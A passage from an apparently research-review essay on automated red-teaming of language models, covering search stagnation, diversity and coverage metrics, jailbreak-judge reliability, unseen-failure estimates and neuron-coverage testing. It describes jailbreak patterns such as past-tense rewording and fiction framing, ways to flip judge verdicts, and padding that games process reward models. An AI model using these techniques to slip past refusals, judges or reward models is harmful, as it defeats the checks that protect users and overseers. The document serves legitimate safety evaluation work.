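
*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared language models that generate new solutions in evolutionary search. Frequent small improvements predicted how good a model's final solution was, but the novelty of its proposals, in the first generation or on average, did not. Less successful runs were more likely to have rare breakthroughs followed by long plateaus. Plateaus therefore still occur in this kind of search, and more varied proposals are not enough to prevent them. However, these searches aimed for a single high score, and a search for many different failures might benefit more from novelty.

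When its search stalls, *ExpEvolve* (2026) has a language model read the eight best programs found so far and name two to four properties they share. A judge then decides which of the search's stored ideas work only in combination with those properties. The program then prompts the model to consider whether other combinations could do better than the one on which the search has stalled. A red-teaming version might find that all its best attacks are set in thrillers, even if nobody had listed thrillers as a category. It would still depend on the language model to recognize what the attacks have in common.

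In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model proposes a new target for an artificial-life simulation at each iteration. The novelty score, which measures how much the simulation's final appearance differs from its earlier states, rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last iterations. Typical scores were about 0.05. The increase is probably real, but comparing only the first and last iterations can't show whether novelty was levelling off. None of these three experiments included a neutral shadow or ran for nearly as long as the Geb runs.

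### Which causes of stagnation apply to red-teaming

Researchers have proposed three main causes of plateaus: the space of possible results is too small, the environment does not change, or the measure of novelty is fixed.

Free text allows far more prompts than a search could exhaust. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens are possible. Searches that assemble attacks from a list of parts have much less room, and Mitra's ran out of new combinations of strategy and encoding just as the original POET ran out of obstacles. A mutator that keeps producing variations on the same few ideas also makes the space much smaller in practice.

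The scale of a test can rule out some results. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) reran a varied set of small simulated worlds at six sizes and for seven durations. Some of the larger worlds contained structures bigger than an entire small world. Similarly, a search limited to single prompts can't find a failure that takes fifty turns of conversation or several interacting agents to develop.

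Most red-teaming searches have a fixed environment because they attack a target that never changes. Changing the target doesn't fully solve the problem. Diversity still levelled off when Yun and colleagues repeatedly repaired their target, and joint training narrowed the range of attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker produced. In one of Maley's models, where hosts could evolve defences against parasites, each successful adaptation provoked a response that made it useless, so the population changed constantly without accumulating much. Attackers and defenders could likewise keep repeating earlier attacks and defences if a model forgets old defences as it learns new ones.

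Adding harm categories to the judge, as DiveR-CT did, is closer to setting new tasks in Avida. This can restart a stalled search, but people still choose its direction.

Fixed measures of novelty are probably the most serious of the three problems for red-teaming, because most searches rely on them. Enhanced POET suggests an alternative. A tester could keep several versions of the target, each with a different fix, and describe an attack by how well it works on each. Two prompts with nearly identical wording would count as different if they got past different fixes. Yun and colleagues' method already produces a series of repaired targets that a tester could use for this.

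Even this measure would miss some differences. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) recommends supplementing general measures with ones made for the particular system. In red-teaming, people therefore have to read the attacks and revise the measure as they go.

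The comparison with artificial life fails in some respects. Survival is a sign of usefulness in Geb, but an attack may survive in an archive only because the search failed to find a better one for that cell. Red-teamers don't need to infer usefulness from age, since they can check directly whether an attack works and which fixes stop it. An attacker built on a language model also starts with far more than Tierra's very simple initial population, because the model has learned from much of what people have written about deception and persuasion. The variety in its early attacks may come mostly from that text, and may be a poor guide to what the search will discover later.

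The goals also differ. In artificial life, a plateau is a disappointment. In red-teaming, a fixed target model may have only a limited number of failure classes, and a search that has found them all should stall. But a search that stops finding new failures while some remain produces the same flat curve. Testers could tell the two apart by fine-tuning a copy of the target to fail in, say, ten additional ways, without telling the search's designers what they are. If the search stalls after finding four of the ten, its plateau on the original model is no reason to think that few failures remain.

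## What diversity, coverage and success scores measure

A flat curve is informative only if it plots the right quantity. Most red-teaming papers report how much the prompts differ, how many categories they reach and how many succeed, because a program can compute these figures easily. None of them measures the number of failure classes, and all three can rise while the number of separate weaknesses found stays the same.

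### Scores for difference

BLEU, the score behind Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, measures how many of one text's word sequences also occur in another. Self-BLEU scores every prompt in a set against the others and averages the results, so a lower figure means more variety. Take two harmless questions, "How do people pick a lock?" and "How did people pick a lock?" They share five of six words, three of five word pairs, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

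(5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

The present-tense and past-tense versions of a request overlap a lot in wording, but they can involve two different weaknesses. GPT-4o refused nearly all harmful requests in the present tense and answered most of them in the past tense.

Conversely, two prompts can share no wording, for a BLEU score of 0, and still trigger failures with the same cause. One might ask for a thriller scene about a burglar and the other for a stage monologue by a retired safecracker. If the model reveals too much in both because its refusal training doesn't carry over to fiction, a fix trained on one should work on the other.

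Embedding distance, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, would put the two fiction requests closer together because both concern burglary. But it too would probably score the lock questions as near-copies.

The scores can also differ in how large a change they show. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter and near-copies spread through the archive, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words in context, rose only from 0.74 to 0.83. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, rose from 0.15 to 0.39. The archive's compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text, more than doubled, from 3.10 to 6.35. All three increases indicate less variety, but someone who saw only BERTScore would think little had been lost.

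Counting categories avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on what qualifies a category as covered. In the trivia experiment, Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the grid's cells, but the program also stored unsuccessful questions in empty cells, giving them a fitness of 0.1 instead of 1. If the mean fitness of 0.91 is an average over filled cells, about 90% of the stored questions had succeeded, and they filled about 87% of the grid.

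### What the judge leaves out

When a failure falls outside the judge's criteria, the program discards the prompt that caused it, so the search can't build on it either.

Checking the judge against people doesn't necessarily reveal gaps in those criteria. Four of the *Rainbow Teaming* researchers labelled 100 responses and counted 70% as harmful on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the people 81% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 83% of the time. Random labels at these rates would match about 56% of the time. But the researchers followed Llama Guard's list of harms, so their labels show that GPT-4 judges the listed harms about as consistently as people do, but can't reveal what the list omits.

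Judges also miss harms that are on their lists. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed 57% to 100% of the verdicts from general chat models acting as judges. A single refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% to 88%. A target model might well begin with a refusal and then comply, and a search with such a judge would often discard the prompt that caused this. The same changes reversed at most 6.7% of a dedicated classifier's verdicts, though an attack optimized against its weights reversed 21 of 30.

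Some judges may refuse to process harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as the judge.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

False alarms cause the opposite problem, as Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity test shows. Samvelyan and colleagues searched a grid of ten attack tactics and ten prompt lengths for prompts that would get a model to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. They scored the archives with CyberSecEval, an automatic evaluation, and had human experts assess one run for each target.

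| Target model | Success rate, automatic | Success rate, human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The perfect automatic scores are unsurprising, because the search had used CyberSecEval's method to decide which prompts to keep. They also don't reflect a difference between the models, since the experts rejected about a fifth of the supposed successes against the two larger ones. Those two models also served as the judges, so they may have misjudged their own output, but size or chance could explain the pattern equally well.

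A judge with a low error rate can still fill an archive with false alarms. Suppose the target model is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. A search that tries 320 prompts for each cell will get at least one false alarm in about 96% of cells (1 − 0.99³²⁰), and it will keep those prompts because they score highest.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in an attack called BoN, which counts as successful if the judge flags any one of many responses. In one comparison, BoN had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the precision, so a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.4 give a corrected rate of 36%.

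*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that papers report precision along with recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. For a diverse search, people should measure precision on the final archive, where the judge's false alarms accumulate. To estimate recall, they also need to read a sample of the responses that the search discarded, without using a list of harms. That sample is also where they are most likely to find failures that nobody had named.

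*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It replaces the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks, accepting more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms. This trade-off makes sense for comparing attacks, but less sense for discovering new kinds of failure, because a missed attack may be the only example of its kind.

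### What a coverage figure can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that repairing the failures in 96% of an archive's cells doesn't guarantee that the worst remaining failure is mild.

Process reward models score each step of a worked solution, and developers use them to choose between answers or to train other models. Shihab and Afrin looked for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score, and measured an edit's severity by how much the score rises. They distinguish cells where the search has tried something, cells where it has found a working attack, and cells where a repair has brought severity below a proven limit. Only the third kind supports a guarantee. A new search that fails to break a repaired cell provides evidence of safety but does not prove it.

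In the proof, all 100 cells have a severity of 0.9, and a perfect repair reduces 99 of them to zero. The average falls to 0.009, but the worst case is still 0.9. The same can happen at any coverage below 100%, so coverage alone can't guarantee a milder worst case. Coverage can limit the average severity and the share of cells that remain vulnerable, provided the repair doesn't make other cells worse.

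To limit the worst case, testers also need to know how far apart attacks are and how quickly severity can change between them:

worst remaining severity ≤ ε + *L* × *r*

Here ε is the highest severity among the attacks testers have checked after the repair. The covering radius, *r*, is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one. The smoothness constant, *L*, is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. With ε = 0.02, *L* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, no remaining attack can have a severity above 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12.

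For attacks on language models, *L* is probably large. Changing the tense of a request raised GPT-4o's compliance from 1% to 57%. If the two versions are 0.05 apart, *L* must be at least 0.56/0.05, or 11.2. To get *L* × *r* down to 0.1, testers would need a checked attack within 0.009 of every possible attack, which isn't feasible for free text.

Shihab and Afrin also illustrated the formula with one of their own archives. With *L* estimated at 0.46, the limit was 0.48 whether they assumed checks on 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells, because the distance to the farthest unchecked cell stayed the same. It fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25. Even the 0.02 limit isn't guaranteed, because the true *L* may be higher than the estimate and a single cell contains many different edits.

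Their controlled test used an artificial map of 576 cells with known severities, mostly mild with a few peaks. After MAP-Elites explored the map, an idealized repair reduced the severity of every cell the search had reached to about 0.02.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
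| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search covered about 155 more cells without improving the worst case. At 96% coverage, only about 23 cells remained uncovered, but one had a severity of 62% of the original maximum. Real fine-tuning would probably leave more failures, since training on one attack from a cell may not stop the others in it.

### One cause in ten cells

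The experiments on real reward models show that coverage can be a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has or how serious they are. Shihab and Afrin attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 solutions to school mathematics problems, using five types of edit at five strengths. They found 44 successful edits across ten of the 25 combinations of type and strength, and the largest increase in score was 0.294.

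Most of the strongest edits put a wrong answer into the solution and then added plausible checking steps. The solution's score was the average of its step scores, so extra steps with high scores raised it. For example, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises the score to 0.8. Shihab and Afrin first thought the steps had to look like verification, but in a control, padding with no mathematical content also worked. All 47 successful edits in that control came from padding rather than from only corrupting the reasoning.

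Someone reading the archive might have counted ten problems, or at least several, when there was mainly one. Scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the average across steps cut the number of successful edits from 44 to 1, because adding steps can't raise the minimum. On harder problems, this change left 19 successful edits, but the largest gain was 0.020, compared with 0.232 under average scoring.

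Edits succeeded in all 25 cells for a second reward model, from RLHFlow, but none raised its score by more than 0.005. Coverage alone makes it look far more vulnerable than Qwen's model. Shihab and Afrin excluded the result for a third model after they realized that their program had failed to read its scores and was recording zeros, which made the model seem immune to every edit.

### Whether archive diversity helped the repair

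Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the Qwen model on attacks from about half of the problems and ran new searches on the other 54. They compared the archive's attacks with random edits, an exhaustive set and the strongest attacks alone.

| Training data | Problems with a successful attack afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 54 |
| Correct solutions only | 8 of 54 |
| Archive | 2 to 4 of 54 |
| Random edits | 2 of 54 |
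| Exhaustive set | 2 of 54 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 of 54 |

The alternatives worked at least as well as the archive, though each used 13 training pairs compared with the archive's 20. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came from adversarial training (training on attacks), not from the archive's diversity.

This setting made it hard to show a benefit from diversity. With 45 attempts per problem and only 25 cells, any method could try nearly every cell, and random search found successful edits in 48% of them, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. The 20 archive attacks used for training were also all of one type. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, which covered a wider range of attacks, the source of the training data made a large difference. But few papers on diverse red-teaming include controls like these, and without them a successful repair is weak evidence that diversity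 helped.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Measuring coverage requires a list of cells. Ecologists have long worked without one, because nobody can list a rainforest's insect species before collecting them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their statistics to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each input is like a captured insect, and the path it takes through the software's code is like the insect's species.

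The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be of an unseen kind is:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of samples

Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts, and 12 kinds of failure turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, which is about one in 83. This works because if you removed each prompt in turn and looked for its kind of failure among the other 999, it would be missing 12 times out of 1,000, which suggests how often one more prompt would produce a new kind.

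A related formula estimates how many kinds have not yet been found. If *f*₁ kinds have appeared once and *f*₂ twice, the estimate is approximately *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice, it is about 12.

Böhme tested the approach on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's display made new paths seem more likely over time, because the latest one was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and only 31 seconds old at 24 hours. The software had not crashed, so any input that could crash it belonged to a kind not yet seen. The estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

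All this assumes that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same, which isn't true of a search that builds on its discoveries. Suppose an archive stores the 12 rare attacks and uses each one as a parent. Once each has produced a variant of the same kind, every kind found has appeared at least twice, and the estimate falls from 1.2% to zero, even though the variants provide no information about the kinds still missing.

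Discoveries also make further discoveries easier. Ten minutes into a run on the same library, a forecast based on similar statistics predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the code by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme expected such errors to shrink as a run goes on, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates still put the remaining risk much too low. A tester who trusts them might stop a run that would need to be many times longer to reach the intended level of safety. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test whether the estimates become reliable when the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

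The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. Dividing the 1,021 pieces seen once by 100 inputs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. Three of the 100 do, which gives 3%. Red-teamers would need the same correction if one long conversation produced several new failures.

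A tester could avoid the problem of adaptive search by freezing an attacker, drawing 1,000 prompts from it independently and counting the kinds seen once. The estimate would then apply only to what that attacker can write. If it writes only single prompts in English, the estimate would not cover other languages or long conversations.

The tester would still have to decide what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimates to deployed machine-learning systems, treats this as a key step. If every wording counts as its own kind, nearly all 1,000 prompts will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the kinds are ten broad risk categories, each will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. Grouping attacks by which fixes stop them would come closest to counting failure classes, but it requires training and testing many fixes. Fuzzers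 can group inputs with little extra work by the path each takes through the code. A neural network runs largely the same code for every input, so some testers have tried using its neurons' activity instead.

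## Coverage of a model's internal states as a guide to testing

If a program has 1,000 statements and a test suite runs 800 of them, the suite's statement coverage is 80%. The tests can't have exposed mistakes in the other 200, so the testers know where to look next. They don't have to guess beforehand what kinds of mistake the program contains, which makes coverage attractive to anyone who wants to find kinds of failure they haven't thought of.

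### Counting active neurons

DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, applied the idea to neural networks. It counts a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons

A tiny example network in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) takes two numbers as input and has two hidden layers, A and B, with three neurons each. Each neuron adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

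| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, the first input activates A2, B2 and B3, for 50% coverage. The second activates A1, A3, B1 and B3, which brings coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 2, the same two inputs activate only the three B neurons, for 50% coverage.

DeepXplore alters existing inputs to simultaneously raise coverage and make several models built for the same task disagree. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the answers or list the possible failures. But in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) found that this check misses mistakes that all the models share and sometimes flags correct answers.

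### Finer units

DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, looks at how strongly each neuron responds. Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data range from 0 to 10:

- K-multisection coverage divides this range into *k* equal sections and counts those reached. With *k* = 5, outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five sections, or 40%.
- Boundary coverage counts the regions outside the range. An output of 12 covers the upper region but not the lower one.
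- Strong activation coverage counts only the upper region.
- Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that have ranked among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input.

Sun and colleagues adapted a rule for testing aircraft software, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Their version applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches the first neuron on or off, leaves the rest of its layer as it was, and switches the second neuron too. The two inputs in the table switch all three A neurons at once, so they cover none of the nine A–B pairs, even though they activate every neuron. Testing pairs takes more work than testing single neurons because a large network has far more pairs than neurons.

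Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how unlike the training data an input's activations are. One version starts with the nearest training example that has the class the model predicted, and divides two distances:

surprise = distance from the input to that example / distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class

If a model labels an image as a 7, the nearest 7 in the training data is 2 units away, and that 7 is 4 units from the nearest training image of another digit, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. If the nearest 7 were 6 units away instead, the surprise would be 1.5. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the test inputs reach. An upper limit on surprise can exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a model that reads traffic signs. Surprise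 resembles the novelty score in novelty search, but it compares inputs with the training data instead of with earlier discoveries.

NLC (neural coverage), from Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), has no thresholds or sections. It measures how much the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together, across the test suite. For a layer with *m* neurons, the score is:

NLC = (1/*m*²) × the sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all pairs of neurons *i* and *j*

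The sum includes each neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, and counts every pair of different neurons twice. Two neurons with variances of 4 and 2 and a covariance of 1 therefore score (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2. The model's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

### What high coverage leaves unfound

Real networks can be nearly as easy to cover as the toy one. Sekhon reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with two inputs, and then found many more failures. According to Sekhon, Sun and colleagues showed that 25 random inputs could come close to full coverage. Not every network is this easy to cover, since ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5% of neurons in LeNet-1 and two related networks. But when a few inputs are enough, coverage stops guiding the search almost immediately.

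Finer criteria take longer to satisfy, but satisfying them may have little to do with finding mistakes. Early papers supported their criteria by showing that coverage rose when they added adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the model. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding any inputs would raise coverage. Their first 5,000 ordinary images gave 58.53% k-multisection coverage. Adding another 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to only 63.83%.

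They then compared test sets of equal size across nine combinations of model and dataset. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria generally correlated at most weakly with the share of inputs that were adversarial or exposed errors. A version of surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the combinations. Distance from the training data therefore seems more informative than the number of neurons used, though Chen and colleagues found it unstable and awkward to configure.

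Searching for higher coverage could even make testing worse. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) in which raising neuron coverage could make inputs less natural and coincide with finding fewer faults. A red-teaming search with the same goal might produce a lot of strange text that activates unusual neurons but that no user would write.

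### A score that can fall as tests are added

Kim and colleagues mainly criticize NLC. Two of them had designed a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but simple arithmetic supports their central objection, which is that adding tests can lower a suite's score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so the score falls.

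Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested ignoring any input that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score reaches 25, then rises to 62.5 with the other two. If 10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the other two tests are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real image sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 10.42% below it on the larger ImageNet. A developer comparing two test suites could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

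NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show how much remains untested. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every model tested, so NLC largely measures that layer. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill. They acknowledge that this wouldn't solve the problems of order and falling scores. The determinant would also be zero for any test suite with no more inputs than the layer has neurons, which makes it impractical for language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons.

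They also criticize how researchers test such measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 different images must be more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and checked whether each criterion ranked them that way. Kim and colleagues chose 100 images from separate clusters and made noisy copies. On a measure that compares how often neurons take each value, these copies were over 100 times closer to the full set than copies of images from a single cluster. This shows that a ranking by diversity depends on the measure, much as Shelar and Desell's number of attack groups depended on their threshold. It doesn't show that the copies were diverse, since two sets can have similar average activity for different reasons.

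Kim and colleagues recommend testing whether a criterion responds to known faults, including ones researchers plant deliberately. In a small trial with 101 models damaged in this way, the ordinary test images exposed 44. Images altered to lie closer to the model's decision boundaries, without changing its answers, exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of such altered images must be weaker.

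### Language models and harmless noise

Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The models were old and small, and the largest in the main comparisons was Llama 2 7B. Most tasks had a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

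The researchers took texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. One set contained spelling and word changes that left the model's answer unchanged. The other contained similar changes that made the answer wrong. In one example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" was enough to cause an error. If coverage detects errors, the second set should increase coverage much more than the first.

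The harmful changes raised coverage barely more than the harmless ones. For Llama-style models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the difference was about 0.3 points (Ren and colleagues report both 0.32% and 0.28%). Harmless changes therefore produced at least 95% of the increase. The remainder was often statistically significant, but it is too small to help a tester identify which inputs matter.

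Coverage was better at tracking simple diversity. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with altered copies of a few texts, and coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting. With text-generation tasks included, the total was 44 of 55. Coverage also ranked sets by category balance in 30 of 33 combinations. Most of the failures came from NLC or from low thresholds at which nearly every neuron already counted as active. The test with altered copies uses the design that Kim and colleagues criticized, so it mainly shows that coverage can detect near-copies. The category test shows that coverage rises when a suite includes a second known category, but it doesn't show that coverage can help find an unknown one.

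Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. They made 10,000 altered texts with each method and counted those that changed the model's answer.

| What guided the search | Texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from using all three was 4.56 percentage points, which matches the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results. Ren and colleagues call the gain slight, but 2,045 is 29% more than 1,589, which would be a useful improvement if coverage caused it.

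A simpler explanation is that the guided search could alter the same text several times. It put texts that raised coverage back in the queue to be altered again, while the random method apparently altered only the original texts. A heavily altered text is more likely to draw a different answer, whatever its coverage. Combining three criteria keeps more texts in the queue, which would also explain why the combination did best. The experiment lacked a control search that keeps the same number of texts but chooses them at random, like the neutral shadow in artificial life. Computing the three criteria also took about 265 seconds, which a random search could have used for more attempts.

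### Learned features in place of neurons

Internal activity contains some information about attacks. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou (2024) found different patterns of neuron coverage for ordinary queries and jailbreaks, and used these patterns to tell the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Part of the difference may come from the length and odd format of many jailbreaks. Counting active neurons may also be a poor way to extract the information.

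In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count directions in a model's activations rather than its neurons. They record activations in the model's middle layers for 100 harmful prompts from chosen categories, then use PCA to find the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. One of their six criteria is the share of these directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly. Other criteria count pairs of directions active together, or clusters of prompts that the test suite has reached.

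The researchers wanted coverage to rise with successful jailbreaks but not with harmless prompts or rewordings. They tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two collections of harmful prompts. The table shows how much the average score rose when they added prompts of each kind to a test suite.

| Prompts added | RACC, first collection | Neuron criteria, first collection | RACC, second collection | Neuron criteria, second collection |
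|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron criteria more than successful jailbreaks did, which can mislead testers. In another experiment, half of the available prompts were either rewordings or harmless. Only 25% of the prompts that neuron coverage selected from the first collection were useful, compared with an average of 50% for random selection. The RACC criteria reached 66% to 75%.

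RACC achieves this by relying again on categories the designer chose. Wei and colleagues drew the 100 starting prompts from two categories of harm. Test prompts from two other categories produced about 25% lower coverage than test prompts from the original two. The researchers present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it is a drawback for discovery, because a search guided by RACC would tend to undervalue harms that the starting prompts left out.

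Rewordings could also be a problem for coverage. A past-tense request should add little coverage because it is a rewording, but a lot because it is a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues didn't test this case, so it isn't clear how much coverage it would add.

The directions don't always separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The prompt that added most to the criterion for pairs was a harmless question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions, which covered 24 × 23/2 = 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or about 14%. However, one direction was most active on prompts about deception, which the collection had split between the labels "harmful" and "unethical". PCA had found a theme that the two labels shared, though only among prompts that people had already chosen as harmful.

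Sparse autoencoders offer another set of units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers use these features because they are usually easier to interpret than neurons. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure the diversity of training data:

feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the new data / relevant features active in a large reference collection

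If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and a dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%. For each of the 50 missing features, a language model writes candidate texts from a description of the feature. The program then shows the language model one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly as examples. The language model writes new texts, and the program keeps only those that activate the feature strongly.

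Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between this coverage and how well models performed after training on the data. With 2,000 generated examples, their method roughly matched an earlier one that used 300,000. They also found features that carried over between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which would help testers compare several models using the same set of features.

A red-teaming version could turn each missing feature into an instruction for the attacker, which isn't possible with a missing neuron. But the method was built for training data, and its success there doesn't show that it would find failures. It also relies on a language model to decide which features are relevant. If the autoencoder had a feature for the past tense, a model asked to pick safety-related features would probably discard it.

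### Whether internal coverage escapes the designer's categories

Measuring neuron coverage doesn't require anyone to name a harm or an attack style. But it lacks what makes coverage useful in ordinary software. There, a test has to run a statement to expose a mistake in it, and a tester who finds an unused statement knows what to try next. A neuron can be active in thousands of harmless conversations and contribute to a failure only at a certain strength, in combination with many others. A tester who learns that a neuron has never been active doesn't know what prompt would activate it, or whether activating it would matter. Even a complete map would have the weakness of any coverage figure, since testers learn little about the other prompts in a cell by trying one.

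Learned features are easier to understand, but so far researchers have made them useful for testing or training by first choosing the harmful prompts or relevant features. As with Rainbow Teaming's grid, that choice can leave out kinds of failure, but here the omissions are harder to see. A developer can notice that election fraud is missing from a list of ten risk categories much more easily than they can tell what is missing from 64 numerical directions derived from 100 starting prompts.

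Averaging activations across a prompt can also hide a new kind of attack. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the tokens. If one token in a 100-token prompt produces an output of 10 and the rest produce 0, the average is 0.1. Li and colleagues keep the highest value, which would be 10. A change of tense may affect only a few words, so it could barely change the average.

A more promising use of internal features would be to compare successful attacks with failed ones, without deciding in advance which features matter. If a feature for the past tense were active in 60% of successful prompts and 5% of failed ones, it would stand out even if nobody had thought of tense as an attack style. Testers would need access to the model's activations and an autoencoder that had learned such a feature. They would also need to check for coincidences, since comparing 10,000 features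 at the 1% significance level would flag about 100 by chance. They could rewrite failed prompts to activate each flagged feature and see whether the new versions succeed. They could then test whether a fix trained on some of those prompts stops the rest.

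## Optimized inputs that no person would write, and what they reveal

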